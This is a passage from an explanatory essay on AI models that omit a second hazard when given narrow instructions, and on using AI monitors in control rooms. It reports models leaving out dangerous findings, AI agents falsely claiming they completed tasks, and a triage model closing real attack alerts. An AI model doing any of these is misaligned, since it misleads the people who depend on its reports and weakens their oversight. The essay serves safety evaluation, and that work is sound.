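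The effect was weaker in 36 driving cases, where the models had to report the status of the vehicle ahead while a separate hazard arose, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin suggests that obvious hazards are harder to suppress. If so, a narrow task will do the most harm when the signs of the second danger are subtle, as with a masked fault.

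The length of the answer also seems to matter. Asking a single question about the nodule cut reports of the dangerous finding from 100% to almost none, and the answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 under the open instruction. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the danger in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never did. If a crew asks for a one-line answer, the system may leave out a warning about a second danger.

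Shin also gave 24 of the radiology cases to three larger models. GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, though it often reached its output limit before answering, which left only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% when the instruction said that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, had never reported it when told to mention only the nodule. A buyer therefore can't infer from a model's size or maker whether it will report a second danger, and has to test that particular model.

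### Whether the models were only obeying

The models may have left out the second danger because they were following instructions. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following an instruction, and cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma. On this view, instructions narrow what both people and models report, and the omission is still unsafe even when obedience explains it. A model that follows instructions more closely will leave out more when someone asks it the wrong question.

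This reply is good for the nodule work-up, since most doctors who ask for one would want to hear about a collapsed lung. It is much weaker when the instruction was to mention nothing else. Silence was the correct response there, so the 0% in that condition should not be read as a miss rate. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because someone who misses the gorilla is usually surprised to hear about it, but Shin's experiments can't show whether a model missed the collapsed lung or detected it and left it out.

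That distinction affects the remedy. If the models were obeying the narrow request, adding "and mention anything dangerous" to it might be enough. Shin did not compare the two wordings. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on requests with a hidden flaw, such as a reference to an object that was not in the picture, and found that simple prompting brought out reasoning the models had otherwise suppressed. Adding the phrase takes little effort, so it is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

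### How far the result can be trusted

Shin, the sole author, had two AI models score the answers instead of a radiologist. The two judges agreed closely, but they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so a warning at the end of a long work-up would have counted as an omission. When Shin repeated the work-ups three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the danger in 19% to 20% of cases instead of 8% to 9%. Those models may have changed in that time, but the original figures are probably somewhat too low.

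The 64 cases also came from only 16 building blocks, so they contain less information than 64 separate patients would. Allowing for this, Shin gives a 95% range of 33% to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a pilot with real chest X-rays, one model mentioned an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. The judges disagreed too often on real findings for Shin to calculate a reliable rate.

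No independent replication seems to have appeared, and the companies have since released newer models. Tests of related weaknesses point the same way:

- *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 failed on 34.5% of requests where the danger was implicit in the picture, but on only 1.5% when the request stated a malicious purpose.
- *ThinkingGuard* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 average scores of 0.64 to 0.68 on hazards that a model must infer from a combination of harmless-looking things.
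- *MixRea* (2026) tested whether models with an explicit task also take account of subtle cues. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so consistently for 42.8% of the items.

None of the three first checked whether the model could report the same danger when asked directly, so they may be measuring a lack of ability. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a case in which a user supplied a photograph of a hallway with visible flames and asked where the elevator was. The model suggested looking to the right, near the staircase, and did not mention the fire. The paper classes the example as ambiguous because the photograph may not have shown the user's current surroundings.

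### A separate critic, and its false alerts

As a remedy, Shin gave each narrow report and the original case to another model, which looked for critical findings the report had omitted. In this test, GPT-4o mini had omitted the danger in all 24 cases, and the critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught all 24. With so few cases, the critic's true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. Sonnet had already reported nearly everything when asked an open question, so the benefit may come from asking one in a separate step, and a second model may not be necessary.

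The critic also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with no hidden danger (95% Wilson interval 4% to 31%). None of the three alerts reported a nonexistent emergency. One flagged a problem with the advice about the nodule, and the other two flagged missing statements that something was normal or stable.

Suppose a similar critic reviewed a plant once a minute during a two-hour emergency, with the same false alert rate of one in eight. It would raise about 15 false alerts, or one every eight minutes. If a second danger arose in one emergency out of 50, crews would receive about 750 false alerts for each real danger. Reviewing every five minutes would cut this to 150, but a new danger could then go unreviewed for five minutes. Nobody has measured the rate in a plant, and it may be quite different, but with frequent reviews, even a rate that looks low in a paper can produce too many false alerts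 for a control room.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem from MagicSchool, an educational AI service that uses 21 AI evaluators. Real failures became so rare that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumbered them. One of MagicSchool's solutions was to use a panel of evaluators and drop the alert as soon as one of them passed the item. This makes the panel miss more dangers than a single evaluator would. If three evaluators each catch 90% of dangers independently, all three will flag only 73%. MagicSchool therefore kept a set of severe failures to check that the panel still caught them.

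Giving an AI overseer more information can make false alarms more common. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged whether pieces of work were correct. Adding a detailed record of how each piece was produced cut their misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of good and bad items, the record is worth including only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio rises as bad items become rarer, reaching roughly 1,500 if only 1 item in 100 is bad. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it concerned reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points, so organizing the evidence better may help more than adding to it.

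### What the monitor should read, and what it may hide

A monitor that reads only the crew's summaries will tend to repeat the crew's mistakes. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six AI agents ran a simulated supply chain and filed reports, which an AI auditor used to look for the step where a fault had entered. In one version, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Deleting the agents' suspicions from the reports, while keeping their observations, raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%. But when an agent had named the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

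For masked faults, this is a reason to give the monitor the raw readings and withhold the crew's diagnosis. The crew will sometimes be right, so somebody should compare the monitor's explanation with the crew's before acting on either.

Managers should be much more reluctant to let the monitor remove alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an AI model that sorted security alerts closed about 90% of the false ones, which would save analysts a lot of work. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was given evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue. A monitor that can only add or reorder alerts may waste people's time, but it can't remove a warning.

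For a known danger, ordinary software may work better than a general AI model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a search for cases in which AI agents falsely claimed to have completed a task. When each method could flag only 10% of cases, a simple statistical classifier found 72% of the false claims. The best AI judge found 13%, slightly more than the 10% that random flagging would find. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. A classifier built for one kind of failure is also unlikely to recognise a danger that nobody has listed, so an open-ended monitor is more useful for unlisted dangers.

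### How a monitor changes the people beside it

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than is safe and so missing its failures. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of using one's own judgement. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the automation is very reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. Shin cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice. It made no difference whether the advice appeared to come from an AI system or a colleague.

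A person's misses and the monitor's are therefore not independent, so adding a poor monitor can cause more dangers to be missed. Suppose a busy operator working alone misses 40% of unexpected dangers. With a monitor, the operator acts on everything it flags but misses 90% of what it does not flag. If the monitor misses 10% of the dangers, the two together miss 9%. If it misses half, roughly the share that the two Claude models in the table missed in the nodule work-ups, they miss 45%, more than the operator alone. The 90% is invented, but a manager can estimate the real figure in drills where the monitor flags nothing.

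*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends having people record their own view before they see the machine's. In a control room, the person with the overview could write down anything abnormal before opening the monitor's list. A crew may not have time for this in the first minutes of an emergency, so it fits best into the regular reviews of the whole system. The paper also argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills it requires, which is a reason to hold some drills with the monitor switched off.

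### Trials of AI assistance for operators

Recent trials have mostly tested whether assistance helps with the main task, not with a second danger. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, into four groups at a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had the same alarm filtering and on-screen procedures as another, plus AI decision support, so comparing the two isolates the AI's effect. One scenario included an alarm flood, but each scenario centred on a single failure, so the trial can't show whether the AI helps people notice an unrelated one. *AutoGraph* (2025) used a full nuclear simulator to test software that carries out procedures automatically, but with only six graduate students.

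*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports the trial closest to the problem of overlapping dangers. In it, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones, and three or four problems arose within about 17 seconds. A voice assistant did not have time to announce them all. One version of the assistant described each problem in full, in the order they arose. The other left out what the listener already knew from a briefing, saying "battery low" without naming the drone, and used the time saved to announce something else.

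People who received the shorter messages detected more problems, and detected them sooner, without reporting more mental effort. The advantage was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems. This suggests that an AI monitor, which can take up only a limited share of a crew's attention, should use it to report what the crew does not know. However, the experimenters controlled the briefing, so the assistant had good information about what people knew. In a real emergency it would have to estimate this, and if it wrongly treated a rising tank level as already known to the crew, it might omit a warning they needed. Both versions of the assistant gave only accurate alerts, so the trial also could not measure complacency.

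### Testing a monitor before an emergency

A model that starts each run afresh does not remember the last test, as a crew would. A site can therefore test it on hundreds of recorded or simulated emergencies. The second fault should vary between runs, because testing the same fault a hundred times gives little evidence of how the model would handle another. As in crew drills, some runs should contain no second fault.

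Testers should run each emergency with an open instruction and again with the requests a busy crew would make, because small differences in framing can change a model's answers. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test with 60 clinical scenarios, found that models gave more information when the question appeared to come from a doctor than from a patient.

Shin proposes that a model used for safety-critical work should have to report, when given a narrow task, at least a fixed fraction of the dangers it reports when asked an open question. This test is useful, but a model that detects few dangers under either instruction could pass it. The site should therefore also set a maximum miss rate across all the dangers in the test, and repeat the full test whenever the supplier changes the model.
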